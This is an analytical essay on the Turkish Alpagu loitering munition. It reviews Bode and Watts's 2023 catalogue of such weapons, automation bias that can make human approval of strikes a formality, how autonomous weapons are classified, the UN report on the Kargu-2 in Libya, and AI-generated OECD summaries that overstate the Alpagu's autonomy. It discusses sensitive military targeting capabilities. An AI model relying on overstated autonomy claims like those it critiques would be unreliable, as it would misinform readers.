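The Alpagu is one of 24 weapons in a 2023 study of loitering munitions by Bode and Watts, academics at the University of Southern Denmark and Royal Holloway, University of London. They conclude that most such weapons still need a person to approve each attack, and so do not clearly count as autonomous weapon systems. But they argue that this approval can become a formality. They did not test the Alpagu, and nearly all their information about its autonomy comes from STM. Their study therefore cannot confirm STM's claims, but it helps to work out what those claims would mean in practice.

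### A catalogue built from public sources

Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), the factual part of a larger study, covers 24 munitions from companies in ten states. Eight are Israeli, four are American, and two, the Alpagu and the Kargu-2, are Turkish.

The researchers used only open sources, such as brochures, government press releases, news reports and social media posts. Where they could, they started with material from manufacturers and defence ministries, because news reports may be inaccurate or deliberately misleading. This helped them avoid some bad reporting but meant that they relied partly on marketing. They also studied the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, but the munitions they list from those wars do not include the Alpagu.

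Bode and Watts published their report with Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, and they call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their advocacy is relevant when judging their arguments, but it matters less for the catalogue, since anyone can compare its quotations with STM's documents.

Watts and Bode's two-page entry on the Alpagu sorts its automated features under three headings: attack, human control over targeting, and flight. The text under these headings mostly repeats STM's claims, including "autonomous precision strike" and a person in the loop. Of the eight footnotes supporting these passages, seven cite only STM's website or brochure, and the eighth cites two news reports on the 2021 test firing.

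Watts and Bode use the heading "Autonomous attack" for any automation that supports targeting, including the tracking of a moving target. The heading appears in every entry, even the one for the American Phoenix Ghost, for which they found no data on such automation. Its presence in the Alpagu entry therefore does not mean they concluded that the weapon attacks by itself.

STM had dropped "autonomous precision strike" from its brochure by about August 2021, but Watts and Bode quote the phrase from STM's website and say their links still worked in January 2023. The website may have kept the phrase for more than a year after STM removed it from the brochure. If so, STM did not revise all its material at once in response to the Libya report.

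Some details in the entry are wrong. Watts and Bode combine the 2 kg weight of the newer aircraft with the 1.25 m wingspan of the 2017 version. They also list the Alpagu as in service with the Turkish military, although STM said seven months later that it was still negotiating a contract. Neither error concerns the software. They labelled the catalogue "v.1" and asked readers to send corrections.

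### The authors' cautions about their data

Watts and Bode warn that they have not used these weapons or observed their testing, and they call their entries indicative rather than definite. The Alpagu entry is therefore good evidence of what STM advertised in early 2023, but not of what the software did.

Outside researchers warn that "autonomy" means different things to different people. Bode and Watts cite evidence given to a British parliamentary committee that manufacturers may emphasize autonomy in their marketing and downplay it when the United Nations takes an interest. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who says that this autonomy often amounts to correcting the flight path to a target that a human identified. On a more modest reading, STM's "autonomous precision strike" would mean the same thing.

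Bode and Watts add, in a June 2023 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, that information from manufacturers tends to serve commercial agendas. STM had a reason to advertise autonomy when it was looking for its first customers and a reason to stress operator control after the UN panel's report on Libya, so the caution of its later statements does not in itself make them more reliable.

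The researchers also caution that a munition's use depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. A munition may have an automated feature that its users have switched off or forbidden, and armies seldom publish these orders. Neither the catalogue nor STM's brochures can show how the Alpagu's foreign buyers use it.

### Does the study find AI in the Alpagu?

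The study is inconsistent about whether sources describe the Alpagu as using AI. In a footnote to the report, Bode and Watts write that they found references to AI for only two of the munitions, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. Yet the catalogue's Alpagu entry quotes STM on "deep learning algorithms", and the report describes deep learning as a method of machine learning, which it treats as a technique of AI. In another footnote, they list the Alpagu among eight munitions whose makers or other sources describe some form of target or object recognition software.

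Bode and Watts do not explain the discrepancy. They may have counted only munitions that a source explicitly linked to "artificial intelligence", as many news articles did with the Kargu-2. Or they may have meant only munitions already in use, though their catalogue lists the Alpagu as in use.

An oversight seems more likely, because STM had advertised the Kargu-2 with almost the same phrase about image processing and deep learning, and the researchers treated that phrase as a reference to AI. Similarly, the list of eight munitions omits the Lancet-3, although the catalogue quotes the manufacturer as saying that it can locate and strike a target autonomously. The researchers do not appear to have checked the two footnotes against all 24 entries.

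Neither footnote establishes what the Alpagu contains. The first is not a finding that the weapon lacks AI, and the second relies on advertising that Bode and Watts say they could not verify.

### How approval can become a formality

Bode and Watts are concerned about operators responding to targets that software presents instead of searching for targets themselves. To respond well, operators need to know how the software tends to fail, understand the situation around the target, and have enough time to disagree. Soldiers near the front may lack all of these. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, which researchers call automation bias. An operator may therefore approve almost everything, making human control "more nominal than meaningful".

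The evidence for this comes mainly from air defence, where crews have worked with automated targeting for decades. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) draws on three airliners shot down between 1988 and 2020 and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bode argues that problems in how operators and complex systems worked together contributed to these failures. Operators often had only a couple of seconds to decide.

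The comparison with the Alpagu is imperfect because an air defence crew that hesitates may be hit by a missile, whereas an Alpagu operator usually loses only a munition. The Alpagu's operator also has minutes rather than seconds to decide and can watch the target on video. However, a reader commenting on Bode and Watts's blog post suggests that operators may attack the wrong target rather than waste a munition they cannot recover. This is speculation, but STM lists no return feature for the Alpagu, so the operator would be more tempted to strike as its battery ran down.

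The Alpagu's flight time allows a rough test of the argument. At 8 km, one munition has about 500 seconds for the search and attack. If its software presented ten possible targets in that time, the operator could spend an average of 50 seconds on each, long enough to look again or ask another soldier by radio. If one person handled four munitions, each presenting ten possible targets, the average would fall to 12.5 seconds. Moving in from 300 m to 100 m for a closer look would take ten of those seconds at cruise speed, during which the other three video feeds would go unwatched.

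An operator who relies on the video is limited by image detail as well as time, and has the same picture as the software. At the resolution assumed earlier for illustration, a car 300 m away is about 17 pixels long. If the software labels those pixels "vehicle", the operator can confirm that they look like a vehicle, but probably not that the vehicle belongs to the enemy. For approval to be a real check, the operator would need a closer view or separate information, such as a report from a scout.

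This argument assumes that the Alpagu's software finds targets, which STM has not clearly said since 2021. If the software only tracks what an operator marks, it makes no suggestions for the operator to trust too readily. Handling four munitions would still be difficult, but the main part of the argument would not apply.

Bode and Watts are also concerned that a weapon able to search a large area for a long time makes it harder to foresee where, when and against whom it will be used, whether or not it has target-finding software. In their blog post, they put the endurance of anti-personnel loitering munitions at between 15 minutes and six hours, and their range at between 5 and 50 km. The concern is milder for the Alpagu because it has the shortest endurance in that group, so less can change on the ground between launch and attack.

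Other ways of using the Alpagu would strengthen the concern. STM said in 2020 that armed drones could launch it, which would let it search far from the soldiers on the ground. Bode and Watts also quote STM as advertising the Alpagu for use "as a herd". This is probably a literal translation of the Turkish *sürü*, which means both "herd" and "swarm". It is unclear from the phrase whether the munitions would coordinate or soldiers would simply launch several at once.

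### Why approval still matters for classification

Bode and Watts accept that even a hurried or badly informed approval is a human decision to attack. They write that weapons whose operators authorise each strike "cannot neatly be classified" as autonomous weapon systems, because a person rather than a sensor reading triggers the use of force. In their blog post, they say that loitering munitions do not currently appear to be used as autonomous weapons.

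The ability to abort an attack matters less in deciding whether the Alpagu is an autonomous weapon system. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a person may supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to override it. An Alpagu that attacked unless someone stopped it would therefore qualify, even with a working abort button, while one that waited for approval would not.

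Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compare autonomous weapons with decision support systems, software that gives people information or recommendations. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it directly, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. They warn that automation bias can turn that person into a "passive approver", and that the distinction can become unclear in practice. An Alpagu that found targets and waited for approval would resemble a decision support system until it attacked.

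Bode and Watts worry that users could later drop the approval step. They write that the munitions in their study appear to have a "latent capability" to find and attack targets without further human intervention. Their evidence does not establish this for the Alpagu. It would require both a working detector and software that could pass a detected object to the tracker and start the dive without an operator's command. STM has advertised the detector, but the catalogue cites no evidence that the software exists.

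Loitering munitions may also improve human control. Bode and Watts cite the analysts Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, who say that time over the target may help soldiers tell combatants from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles. The Alpagu's operator can watch the target and abort the strike, while a mortar crew usually cannot see where a shell is heading or call it back. Bode and Watts reply that loitering munitions make it less certain where a strike will happen. Which weapon is safer for civilians depends partly on whether the soldiers have already identified a target when they fire.

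By 2025 the debate had moved from whether a human is involved to how much control that human has. Bode notes that states have endorsed human control or oversight in several international documents, most of them non-binding, but have not agreed on how much is enough. She argues that armies are settling the question through the weapons they buy and how they use them. She writes that people still authorise attacks, but that speed, complexity and the need to oversee several systems compromise their control. STM's phrase "Man-in-the-Loop" could describe good control or very little, because it does not specify how long the operator has to decide or what they can see.

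### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Bode and Watts reproduce the UN panel's allegation about the Kargu-2, which takes up one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. The panel described attacks in March 2020 on convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted them down, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

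The word "or" in the panel's paragraph makes it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. Bode and Watts note that the panel did not explicitly say whether the Kargu-2 was operating in an autonomous or a manual mode, or whether its strikes killed anyone. A munition can attack without a data link by flying to coordinates entered before launch, a function STM advertised for the Kargu in 2018. The panel seems to have meant more than this, since it wrote of a "fire, forget and find" capability, but the paragraph contains no evidence that the munitions found their own targets. Wreckage could show which weapon exploded, but would not normally show who or what had chosen the target.

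Bode and Watts compared STM's marketing of the Kargu-2 before and after the UN report and concluded that the company had most likely changed its language rather than the weapon's capabilities. The timing makes this a reasonable inference, but they did not inspect the software.

None of this shows what the Alpagu can do, because the Kargu-2 is a different aircraft. Turkish forces had used the Kargu-2 since 2018, while STM was still testing the Alpagu three months after the attacks in Libya. The two weapons might share software, but STM has not said so. The case is more useful as evidence of how STM describes its weapons.

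### How claims harden in retelling

Bode and Watts dropped a qualification when they summarised their 2023 report. In the report, they stressed that the UN panel had not specified the Kargu-2's mode of operation. In a blog post the following month, they wrote that the panel "argued" that Libyan forces had used the weapon to attack autonomously. Bode repeated this firmer version in 2025. Someone who read only the shorter texts would think the panel had made a clearer allegation than it did.

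A similar but larger change of meaning appears in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents. Its *Turkey Exports AI-Enabled Kamikaze Drone ALPAGU for the First Time* summarises the Alpagu's first export and states that the weapon "autonomously detects and attacks targets". In STM's announcement, "autonomously" applied only to navigation, and an operator controlled detection and attack.

The OECD marks this summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as the OECD's official views. The entry lists ten articles, all from Turkish outlets and dated 17 November 2023, so they probably all derive from STM's announcement and are not independent confirmations. The monitor's notes on the articles are also inconsistent. According to one, the Alpagu can engage targets "independently", while according to the last, it has "autonomous operation under operator control".

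A second entry, the OECD's *Export of Turkish AI-Enabled Armed Drones to NATO/EU Country Raises Risk Concerns*, covers the European sale of January 2026. Its AI-generated summary calls the Kargu and the Alpagu "autonomous weapon systems", although STM again said when it announced the sale that an operator controls both detection and attack.
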